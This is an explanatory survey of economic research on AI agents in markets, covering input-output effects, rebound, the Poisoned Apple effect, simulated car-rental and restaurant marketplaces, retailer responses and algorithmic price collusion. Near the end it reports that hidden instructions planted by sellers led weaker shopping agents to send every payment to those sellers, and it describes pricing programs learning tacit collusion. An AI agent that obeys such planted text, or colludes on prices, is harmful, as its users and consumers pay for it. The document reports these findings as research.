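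Greenwald and Stiglitz put the general result in an equation. Let t be a small tax or subsidy, and let z be something other than a price that affects people or firms, such as average quality or pollution. Let π_f be the profit of firm f, and let E_h be the least that household h must spend to stay as well off as it is now. Finally, let W be the money the government has left after compensating every household for the change. Starting from an economy without taxes, and with slightly simplified notation,

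$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\sum_f \frac{\partial \pi_f}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{dz}{dt}-\sum_h \frac{\partial E_h}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{dz}{dt}$$

Prices do not appear on the right-hand side because sellers gain what buyers lose from a price rise. Price changes matter only if they change z. In an ideal market, no such z responds to the tax, so the right-hand side is zero and no small tax or subsidy can make everyone better off. In the laptop market, a rise in average quality increases the profits of firms that buy laptops and reduces what households must spend, so both terms add to W.

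A tax in one market can reduce harm in another. Greenwald and Stiglitz give the example of a tax on alcohol that reduces car accidents. A small tax helps because insured drivers do not bear the full cost of their crashes, but each increase also takes more enjoyment away from drinkers, so beyond some point raising the tax does more harm than good. The theorem shows that a helpful tax or subsidy almost always exists, but not that the gain would be large or that a government would choose the right one, a political question that Greenwald and Stiglitz set aside.

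### Leontief's input-output calculation

Firms also affect one another through the goods they buy. In 1936 the economist Wassily Leontief published a table of what American industries bought from each other. He used it to work out how demand for one industry's products affects all the others.

Take an imaginary economy with two sectors, computing and electricity. To produce £1 of computing, the computing sector uses 20p of its own output and 40p of electricity. To produce £1 of electricity, the electricity sector uses 30p of computing and 10p of its own output. These input shares form a table A, in which each column shows what one sector buys:

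$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.3\\0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let d be final demand, meaning what households and other outside customers buy from each sector, and let x be each sector's total output. The sectors must produce enough for these customers and for each other, so

$$x=Ax+d,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=(I-A)^{-1}d$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged when it multiplies them. For this economy,

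$$(I-A)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.667&1.333\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose households start using AI agents and buy £1 more of computing. The first column shows that the computing sector must produce £1.50 more and the electricity sector 66.7p more. Of that electricity, 40p goes directly into the £1 of computing that the households bought. The other 26.7p comes from later rounds, in which each sector produces the inputs needed for the previous round's output.

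| Round | Extra computing (£) | Extra electricity (£) | Total extra electricity so far (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households' purchase | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.631 |
| All rounds | 1.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The inverse matrix adds up all the rounds at once, as it does for a press perturbation in a food web. The ecologists' formula becomes Leontief's if J is A − I and K is the extra demand. The calculation that Salas and Borrett applied to 50 ecosystem models also derives from Leontief's.

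Leontief's calculation assumes the input shares stay fixed. If electricity became expensive, computing firms might buy more efficient chips and use only 20p of electricity for each £1 of computing. The extra £1 of demand would then require 30.3p of electricity in total instead of 66.7p. An analyst who used last year's shares would make the same mistake as an ecologist who measured how much grasshoppers eat in a cage without spiders.

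### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot rely on patterns in past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy may change the behaviour that produced the patterns. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by letting inflation rise. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they would factor it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear.

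A firm that runs AI agents can make the same mistake. Suppose a coach company receives 200 refund claims a month for £20 each. About 10% are invalid, but the company pays them all because the invalid claims cost it only £400, while an employee to check claims would cost £3,000. The firm sees that the company always pays, so it expects to receive £200,000 a month by filing 10,000 claims. At that volume, however, invalid claims would cost the company £20,000, so it would hire the employee.

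Lucas's remedy was to model the reasons for people's behaviour. Someone who knew what the employee would cost could predict that the company would start checking at about 1,500 claims a month, even though it had never checked one. Such predictions are harder when the reasons are unclear, as they often are with other firms' agents.

### The rebound effect

When an activity becomes cheaper, people usually do more of it, which offsets some of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865. More efficient steam engines needed less coal for each job, but they made steam power so much cheaper that people found many new uses for it, and Britain burned more coal than before.

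In a simple model, when the cost of an activity falls to 1/k of what it was, people do it k^η times as often. The elasticity of demand, η, measures how strongly they respond to the cost. Their total spending on the activity changes by a factor of k^η/k = k^(η−1), so it falls if η is below 1 and rises if η is above 1, as it did for Jevons's coal.

The extra activity from AI agents can burden other people even when the rebound is small. Suppose a homeowner needs 30 minutes to get a quote from a plumber, so she asks two plumbers and spends an hour. An agent cuts the time per quote by a factor of k = 100, to 18 seconds. If the elasticity η is 0.5, she asks 20 plumbers and spends six minutes. She still saves 54 of the 59 minutes she would have saved by asking only two. But if each plumber spends 15 minutes on a quote, the plumbers' total work on quotes for her job rises from half an hour to five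 hours. Her own time changes by a factor of k^(η−1), while theirs changes by a factor of k^η, which is greater than 1 whenever quicker requests lead to more of them.

Plumbers have to recover the cost of the time they spend on quotes from the jobs they win, so they may raise their prices. A neighbour who has no agent and asks only one plumber would then pay more too. Plumbers could instead charge for quotes, which would give homeowners a reason to request fewer.

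Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to increase activity because they can ask for many quotes at once, keep trying after repeated failures, and take on tasks that people would consider not worth the effort. They also expect platforms to limit low-effort actions by charging for them, for example by making people pay to post on social media.

### Tipping between equilibria

An equilibrium is a state in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Some systems have several equilibria, and a small change can move them from one to another.

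In 1978, the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small change in one person's willingness to riot can change what a whole crowd does. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before he will join in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person riots without any encouragement, which is enough for the second, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would riot alone. The two crowds are almost identical, and someone who knew only their average thresholds could not have predicted the different outcomes.

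The same could happen with restaurants that demand deposits because of phantom bookings. Each restaurant fears losing customers to competitors that do not ask for a deposit, so it waits until enough others demand one. Suppose 100 restaurants have the thresholds of Granovetter's second crowd. One demands deposits, and the other 99 can go without them indefinitely. Then a second restaurant has a bad Friday because of phantom bookings and demands deposits for a month. That is enough for the other restaurant with a threshold of 2, and soon all 100 demand them. When the month ends, the second restaurant keeps its deposits because the other 99 have them. Stopping the phantom bookings would not be enough to undo the change.

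*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a similar jump in the structure of whole industries. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. If AI makes large organisations cheaper to run, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. An earlier draft by Hadfield and Koh adds that the effect on consumers is unclear, because a large firm does not necessarily have the power to raise prices. The jump is a theoretical result, and nobody has observed AI agents causing one.

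### What agents could do to search and prices

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using a market help explain why firms exist. A company that had to find, negotiate with and monitor a new supplier for every small task might find it cheaper to hire employees. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could make these transaction costs very low, which would change what firms do for themselves and what they buy.

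Agents could help consumers by comparing far more products than a person would. They are also less likely to choose an unsuitable phone contract because of a misleading offer. They can negotiate patiently with many sellers at once, because bargaining for longer only uses more computing power. An agent could, for example, start bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday home for summer 2027. If agents consistently chose the better product, firms would have more reason to improve quality and less reason to spend money on persuasion.

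Sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare. A hotel could advertise a room at £80 and add a £25 fee at the last step. If only some agents found a way around the fee, the guests who paid it would subsidise those who avoided it. Lower search costs on one side of a market can also cause congestion on the other, as when job seekers use AI to send so many tailored applications that employers struggle to find the right candidate.

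Past predictions about search costs give some reason for caution. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to because shoppers could compare prices easily. They suggest that agents could even increase these differences by matching people with products that suit their tastes, because a seller can charge more for a product with no close substitute.

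Easier search may not produce better matches either. The earlier draft by Hadfield and Koh describes a model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they represent their owners imperfectly. If enough personal characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two potential partners themselves. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether congestion could also eliminate the benefits of easier search in simpler cases.

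Agents' mistakes can affect other people through prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that mistakes will not distort prices in a large market if they are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, prices will reflect that bias as well as what people want.

Some mistakes by buyers' agents can help other buyers. Suppose a seller with no competitors and no production costs has ten potential customers, seven who would pay £100 and three who would pay £60. The seller earns £700 by charging £100 and £600 by charging £60, so it charges £100. If the agents of two of the seven mistakenly refuse to pay more than £60, charging £100 would bring in only £500, so the seller cuts the price to £60 and everyone buys. The other five who would have paid £100 save £40 each. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical paper by Dai and Koh (2024) in which distorted choices lower prices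 and leave consumers better off even after accounting for the mistakes.

Other models have much worse outcomes. In a model by Ely and Szentes (2023), machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from the rest. In every stable equilibrium, these machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. As with the laptops, the market fails because buyers cannot perfectly tell good products from bad ones. The result follows from the model's assumptions, so it does not show how likely such an outcome is.

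Most of these claims about agents are deductions. The measurements that Shahidi and colleagues cite come from separate studies of narrower systems. In one, algorithmic writing help made job applicants more likely to be hired. In another, job seekers interviewed by an AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by a human. Either gain could have come partly at the expense of other applicants, and only an experiment designed to measure displacement could detect this. Shahidi and colleagues say the overall effect of agents on welfare remains an empirical question.

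*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* explains why better evidence may take time. In Rothschild's account, people first use AI for individual tasks, then spend the time they save on other work, and finally redesign the whole process around agents. Economists have measured productivity gains in the first stage and have begun to study the second. Research on the third must be theoretical for now, although economists can start collecting data to compare with later results. Rothschild also warns against judging agents by an ideal standard, since the people they replace make mistakes too.

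### The Poisoned Apple effect

Giving people another option can make all of them worse off. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 65 minutes. Then engineers build a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads. Everyone takes it, so each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by returning to either original route, which would now take 85 minutes.

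In Braess's example, the drivers use the new road, but Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that a new AI model can change who gains and who loses even if nobody uses it. Their paper, *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, calls this the Poisoned Apple effect.

In their setup, two people called Alice and Bob each choose a language model to act for them, and a regulator chooses the rules. For example, the regulator decides whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds they have to reach a deal. In the bargaining game, the models divide a sum of money that shrinks with delay. If p is the share that Alice gets, the fairness of a deal is

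$$1-4(p-0.5)^2$$

An even split scores 1, a 60:40 split scores 0.96, and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0.

At first, Alice and Bob can choose from four models. Under the fairest rules, Alice can expect 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can also use. Under the same rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that give a fairness of 0.990. Alice can now expect 0.52 and Bob 0.46, even though neither of them uses the new model. Similarly, the spiders with glued mouthparts changed the grasshoppers' behaviour without eating any of them.

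To find out how often this could happen, Shapira and colleagues analyzed records from GLEE, a benchmark in which 13 language models played about 80,000 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion. They used each model's earnings against every other model under each set of rules to calculate which models Alice and Bob would choose. They then took every possible group of two or more models and added each missing model in turn, which gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each of the regulator's two possible goals, fairness and efficiency.

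Releasing a new model often made one side better off and the other worse off. Depending on the game and the goal, up to about three in ten of these cases were Poisoned Apples, in which the regulator changed the rules and neither side used the new model. The old rules were no longer the best available after 43% to 53% of releases. Adding a model often improved the outcome when the regulator aimed for efficiency, but often made it worse when the goal was fairness.

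Letting the regulator ban one model raised the Poisoned Apple share from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with an efficiency goal. The regulator does not necessarily ban the new model, because it may get a better score by banning a different one and changing the rules. In most cases, the share eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

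The study shows that real language models can produce the effect even though nobody designed the models or the games for that purpose, but it does not show that the effect has occurred in a real market. Developers have since replaced the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study also compares every possible combination of models instead of following the order in which companies released them, and real markets have more than two participants.

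The regulator in the study is unusually well informed and quick to act. It knows what would happen under every set of rules, and it switches whenever another set scores even slightly better. In the example, the switch raises fairness by only 0.014 and reduces Bob's payoff by 8%. A real regulator would have to consult the firms involved and rewrite its guidance, so it might well not change the rules for such a small improvement.

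## Shopping agents and the response of sellers

A shopping agent can save its user money by avoiding a fee that most customers pay. The seller may then raise its basic price to recover the lost revenue, so that customers without agents pay both the fee and the higher price. Evidence on how sellers respond to agents comes mostly from simulations, while news reports about real retailers mainly describe which agents they allow.

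### Who pays when some customers avoid a fee

Gabaix and Laibson (2006) modelled markets in which companies advertise a low price and some customers overlook the extra charges. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) explains that, in this theory, customers who pay the extra charges subsidise those who avoid them, because the revenue lets companies advertise a lower price to everyone.

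Suppose a rental car costs a company $80 a day, and competition keeps the company's profit at zero. If every customer also pays $10 a day for an extra that costs the company nothing, the company can advertise the car at $70. Then half the customers get agents that cancel the extra. The company now collects only $5 per customer on average from the extra, so it has to advertise the car at $75. Customers with agents pay $75, which is $5 less than before, and everyone else pays $85, which is $5 more.

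In general, let m be the company's average profit from the fee per customer, and let s be the share of customers who get agents. Then

$$\text{rise in the advertised price}=sm,\qquad \text{saving for each agent user}=m-sm=(1-s)m$$

The agents only move money from some customers to others, because the total saving, s × (1 − s)m, equals the total loss, (1 − s) × sm. Early users gain the most. If 10% of customers have agents, each of those customers saves $9 and everyone else pays $1 more, but at 90%, each saves $1 and the rest pay $9 more. Huang and Xiao apply this calculation to a simulated market and also get a $5 price rise when half of the customers have assistants.

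The calculation assumes that companies keep charging the fee and that customers without agents stay. But a competitor could advertise the car at $80 with no extras, less than the $85 those customers now pay. They would switch only if they noticed the fee, so the theory applies best to charges that customers overlook.

### A simulated car-rental market

Huang and Xiao tested the theory in a market where language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six car rental companies. Each renter had ten hours to fit errands around four appointments. The errands required a car, and a renter who failed to book one paid $120 for taxis. Renters could learn about fees and deadlines only from the contract.

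The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees. They charged up to $15 for refuelling when a renter returned the car with the tank less than seven-eighths full. Only the renter could avoid this fee, by driving to a petrol station. The companies also charged up to $12 for a bundle of extras unless the renter cancelled it online before a deadline stated deep in a 20-clause contract.

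Half of the renters received an assistant. In some runs the assistants could only give advice and reminders, and in others they could also cancel the extras once the renter approved the plan. A tenth of the renters never had an assistant, and Huang and Xiao used this group to measure the effect on non-users.

The companies could see their own accounts and a pricing program's advice, but not which renters had assistants. In each period they chose their fees and set a daily rate within 10% of the program's recommendation. They could also hide a fee in an appendix or make renters cancel by phone.

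To separate the assistants' effect from the companies' response, Huang and Xiao ran each of thirty markets for eight periods without assistants, then copied it and ran the copies for 24 more periods. They added assistants to only some of the copies. The companies kept their existing prices and terms in half of the copies and could adapt in the other half. The copies shared the same renters and random draws, which removed much of the chance variation. Only ten of the markets included the assistants that just gave advice.

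When the companies kept their prices and terms fixed, assistants that could cancel bookings saved their users $13.70 per renter-day. When the companies adapted, the saving was $8.70 in the final eight periods. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from renters getting cars they would otherwise have failed to book, and the companies' price changes hardly affected this part.

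The assistants helped mainly by getting unwanted extras cancelled in time. In preliminary tests, renters without assistants read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the extras in time on only 36% of rentals. The cancellation rate rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel and 93% with one that only gave advice.

### Why non-users paid less than forecast

Before running these markets, Huang and Xiao forecast the results with a simpler simulation. Its renters, assistants and companies followed fixed rules based on the behaviour measured in the preliminary tests.

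| Effect of assistants that can cancel | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' saving on the first day | $13.80 | $13.30 |
| Users' saving after companies adapt | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Share of lost fee revenue that companies recover | 66% | 55% |
| Extra cost to renters without assistants | $3.60 | $0.40 |

The interval for the extra cost to non-users runs from −$0.60 to +$1.30, which is compatible with a small loss, a small gain or no effect, but not with the forecast.

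The forecast was wrong partly because the companies raised their rates by less than half as much as expected. They also cut their fees, and in about a fifth of cases they charged none, which almost never happened without assistants. Everyone benefited from these cuts because the companies could not tell who had an assistant. The share of rentals on which non-users paid for the extras fell by 30 percentage points. At the maximum price of $12, that would save them $3.60 per rental on average, offsetting most of the $4.40 increase in the daily rate.

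Huang and Xiao conclude that the companies' conduct determines whether non-users pay. They tested this by changing who made the companies' decisions. When a different language model played the companies, they charged no fees 87% of the time. In another test, Huang and Xiao announced that the pricing program would set the fees in six of the markets. The share of cases without fees rose from 19% to 89%, and assistant users' savings over the whole run fell from $10.40 to $5.10, largely because there were fewer fees to avoid. Non-users appeared to gain in both tests, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

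The result may not apply to people, mainly because the simulated renters read the terms so often. They did so on 82.5% of days, whereas a study that tracked real online shoppers found that only 0.1% to 1% opened a licence agreement. Hidden fees are more profitable when customers don't read the terms. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that did not read them, about half of the companies obstructed cancellation, and non-users paid $5.60 more. This estimate is also too imprecise to rule out no effect, but it suggests that $0.40 could be too low for real customers.

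The results from the first ten markets were also less reassuring than those from all thirty. Non-users paid $1.71 more in the first ten, with an interval that just excluded zero, and $0.28 less in the next twenty. Huang and Xiao include all thirty in their results but also write that the last twenty were still running when they submitted the paper, so the combined figure needs checking.

### Competing to answer first

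Sellers may also change how they compete if agents choose in predictable ways. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged restaurants, received proposals and paid for one. Other runs used building contractors instead of restaurants.

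The agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. The advantage was sometimes smaller. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5.

If customers' agents take the first offer they receive, businesses would have a reason to invest in speed instead of quality or lower prices. Suppose one restaurant's agent offers a meal for $14 within a second, while another takes 20 seconds to check with the kitchen and offers a better meal for $12. The second restaurant will get few orders until it stops checking. A restaurant where a person answers the messages would do even worse. However, Bansal and colleagues did not let the businesses learn from their results, so it is a prediction that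 businesses would compete on speed.

Most models in this market contacted only a few businesses however many they found, although Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare far more products than a person would. Giving the models 100 search results instead of three reduced total consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to buyers minus what they pay, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

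All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer ones is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and then repeated each choice with the order of the hotels reversed. Five small models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features. *Magentic Marketplace* had similarly found that the leading models showed little preference for the business at the top of the search results. But the models in *PriceBench* saw all the hotels at once, so the test does not show whether newer agents will wait for a better offer.

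Evidence about list order is also mixed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a seller's marketing can offset, found that shopping agents strongly favoured options they saw first. A seller might therefore still gain more by moving up the list than by cutting its price.

The choice of model can also affect what hotels charge. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while a much smaller model, Phi-4 Mini, averaged $393 because it gave less weight to price. If most of a hotel's guests switched to agents like Phi-4 Mini, the hotel could raise its rates and lose few of their bookings. Guests who booked without an agent would then pay more too.

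### When buyers gain or lose

Several papers from 2026 use economic models and simulations to study how sellers might respond. Their conclusions depend on what the agent does for the buyer and what sellers can change.

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that make each check easier and agents that check more things before a purchase. In the paper's model, easier checks leave buyers at least as well off, even after similar companies adjust their prices, but more thorough checks can leave buyers worse off by weakening competition. For example, if an agent finds that only one caterer is free on the customer's date and can accommodate a nut allergy, that caterer can charge the customer more.

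More thorough checks can also harm later customers. If a website records only that a caterer failed a check, later customers cannot tell whether the problem was the nut allergy or the date. They may avoid a caterer that would have suited them, and the website then gets no new information to correct the mistake. Lucier and colleagues show that recording the result of each check can prevent this harm, at least when a buyer pays once for all the checks on a company.

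*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) studies buyers who give too much weight to whichever stands out more, price or quality. Suppose a shop sells two coffee machines. The better one is worth £300 to a buyer and costs £200, while the basic one is worth £100 and costs £80. The better machine costs 2.5 times as much but is worth three times as much, so its quality stands out. The buyer chooses it and gains £100.

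An AI assistant then finds a third machine from another seller, worth £240 to the buyer and priced at £145. The shop cuts the price of its better machine to £190 in response, and the assistant recommends that machine and the new one. The shop's machine now costs 31% more than the new one but is worth only 25% more to her, so its price stands out. If she buys the new machine for that reason, she gains £95, which is £5 less than before. She is then worse off even though the assistant ranked the machines correctly and the best one became cheaper.

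Buyers as a group can gain even when some lose in this way. In the model, an assistant lowers both of the shop's prices if the shop stocks the best and worst of three products. If the shop stocks the best and middle products, the assistant can raise both prices, because the seller of the middle product may give up on bargain hunters and charge everyone else more. An agent that chooses for the buyer avoids her mistake of undervaluing quality, but it can also raise this shop's prices, because that mistake had been holding them down.

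A more accurate agent can also leave buyers worse off once sellers respond. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had a language model choose between subscriptions from two sellers. Each seller could set one of three prices and describe its fees in one of three ways, some harder to follow than others. The model chose the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but 69% of the time when it received verified total prices instead.

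Those percentages give equal weight to every combination of prices and descriptions, but sellers would favour the most profitable ones. A few mistakes at high prices can earn them more than many at low prices. Ning therefore looked for the worst outcome for buyers in which neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. Consumer surplus was 53.1 units with verified totals and 32.9 with the calculator. But when Ning repeated the calculation on random samples of the scenarios, the difference ranged from 33.8 units in favour of verified totals to 13.3 in favour of the calculator. The result shows that greater accuracy does not always bring buyers greater gains, but it does not establish which tool is better.

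In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shopping platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error how to make money. The platform could rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid, and sellers could write descriptions to sway the shopping agent. The agent was a formula that favoured products near the top of the list. Affonso based the strength of this bias on tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

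When only the sellers learned, consumer surplus rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products earned higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%, and when both learned, it fell by 37.1%. Affonso calls this collusion, but the platform and sellers do not compete with each other and never need to coordinate, unlike pricing programs that collude. In further runs with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' tactics harmed buyers only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment.

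The loss depends heavily on the agent's preference for products near the top of the list. That bias alone reduced consumer surplus by 29.4%. If new agents compare the products on a list as evenly as most of the models in Kireyev's test did, the loss should be much smaller. Affonso's agent also never changes, but a developer who saw users overpaying could update the agent.

Sellers might also learn to charge agent users more. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers, such as a consultant who travels often. A second language model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. These estimates rose by about $1.00 for every $1.00 increase in the maximum the researchers had assigned to the customer. When the agent had a confidential budget instead of a personal description,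 the estimates rose by only 21 cents.

Removing personal details from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions still revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. The experiment did not test whether sellers would use the estimates to set prices. If they did, agent users who seemed wealthy could lose some of the money their agents saved them.

### How retailers have responded

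Retailers' best-documented response has been to control which agents can use their websites. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose agent can log in to customers' accounts and place orders. A federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the ban on August 4. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, the court held that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under an anti-hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place in September. The underlying case remained unresolved in early November.

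Amazon argues that the agent endangers customers' data. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. If Perplexity is right, Amazon's advertising revenue is like the rental companies' fees, because Amazon earns it from human shoppers and loses it when an agent shops for them. Other websites have a similar reason to block agents. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that since September 15, 2026, websites new to Cloudflare have by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements.

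*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon also banned Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, published after Black Friday, says that Amazon is reportedly considering reversing the ban. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also indicated that the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?*. This suggests that the dispute is partly about how to divide the money.

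Many retailers allow agents to do some things but not others. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy, while the shopping channel QVC lets them complete purchases. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that Walmart lets Google's Gemini show its products but hands the shopper's basket to its own assistant, Sparky. Walmart therefore controls the last step, where it can still recommend other products.

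Some websites block agents by accident. Walmart agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but bot checks sometimes stopped it. In Huang and Xiao's preliminary tests, requiring customers to cancel by telephone reduced the rate of timely cancellations with an assistant to 13%. A security check that stops an assistant from cancelling could similarly protect a company's fees, even if nobody intended it to.

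Retailers have also changed who pays for mistakes. Target's terms now treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, and Best Buy's terms make shoppers responsible for what their agents do. These terms could be expensive for shoppers. When Visa tested 22 AI models, shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that did not match the shopper's requirements.

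These responses do not show whether any retailer has changed its prices because of agents. Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in online sales during Cyber Week 2026, or about 21%. That can include sales where a shopper asks a chatbot for advice and then buys the product herself. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website, which blocks outside agents, so people or Amazon's own tools probably completed most of those purchases. Retailers may have little reason to reprice until agents make many more purchases themselves.

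Some retailers have started rewriting their websites so that AI systems recommend their products more often, as Guo and colleagues note. This could help buyers if the new pages describe the products more clearly, but less honest sellers could try to deceive agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but some hidden instructions led weaker models such as GPT-4o to send every payment to the businesses using them. An honest restaurant could lose customers this way without changing its menu, prices or service.

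## Pricing and trading agents that react to one another

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to match a price cut. Pricing programs can learn to do this by themselves, and customers then pay more. When a trading program sells, it lowers the market price, which can trigger more sales by other programs. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. The main field studies cover petrol stations in Germany and the stock market crash of May 2010, where the programs were much simpler than today's AI agents.

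### How two sellers keep prices high

Suppose two stalls, A and B, sell similar lemonade that costs $1 a cup to make. Most customers go to the cheaper stall, some prefer one stall's lemonade, and some buy nothing if the price is too high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulate a market like this one. With their numbers, if the stalls charge p_A and p_B dollars, A's daily sales are

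$$q_A=100\cdot\frac{e^{4(2-p_A)}}{e^{4(2-p_A)}+e^{4(2-p_B)}+1}$$

| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.00 | $20.20 |
| $1.66 | $1.66 | $29.25 | $29.25 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because when both stalls charge it, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Someone who owned both stalls would charge $1.92. If both charge $1.92, A can earn an extra $7.25 a day by cutting its price to $1.66, but only until B reacts. Once B matches the cut, A earns $4.50 a day less than it did before the cut. If B matches the cut the next day, A is worse off overall by the third day.

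A's gain depends heavily on how quickly B reacts. If B's owner checked A's price once a month, A could gain about $217 before B responded. If a program checked every day, or every minute, most of that gain would disappear.

A's patience matters too. Suppose B would answer any cut by charging $1.47 for good, so that A would have to do the same. Let δ be the value to A today of $1 of profit tomorrow. A does better by keeping its price at $1.92 if

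$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 41+\frac{22.30\,\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{41-33.75}{41-22.30}\approx 0.39$$

So A would start a price war only if it cared very little about tomorrow. The stalls have made no agreement, but their customers pay 45 cents more per cup. Economists call this tacit collusion, or algorithmic collusion when learning programs arrive at the high price without anyone designing them to.

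### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude unaided. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each price will earn, updates the estimate after every round and sometimes tries other prices. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when sellers had unequal costs or demand, when their number changed and under uncertain market conditions.

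One objection is that such programs learn too slowly to be useful. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that several other simple learning programs needed 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, that is 11 to 1,100 years. A competitor could also exploit a program while it was still learning.

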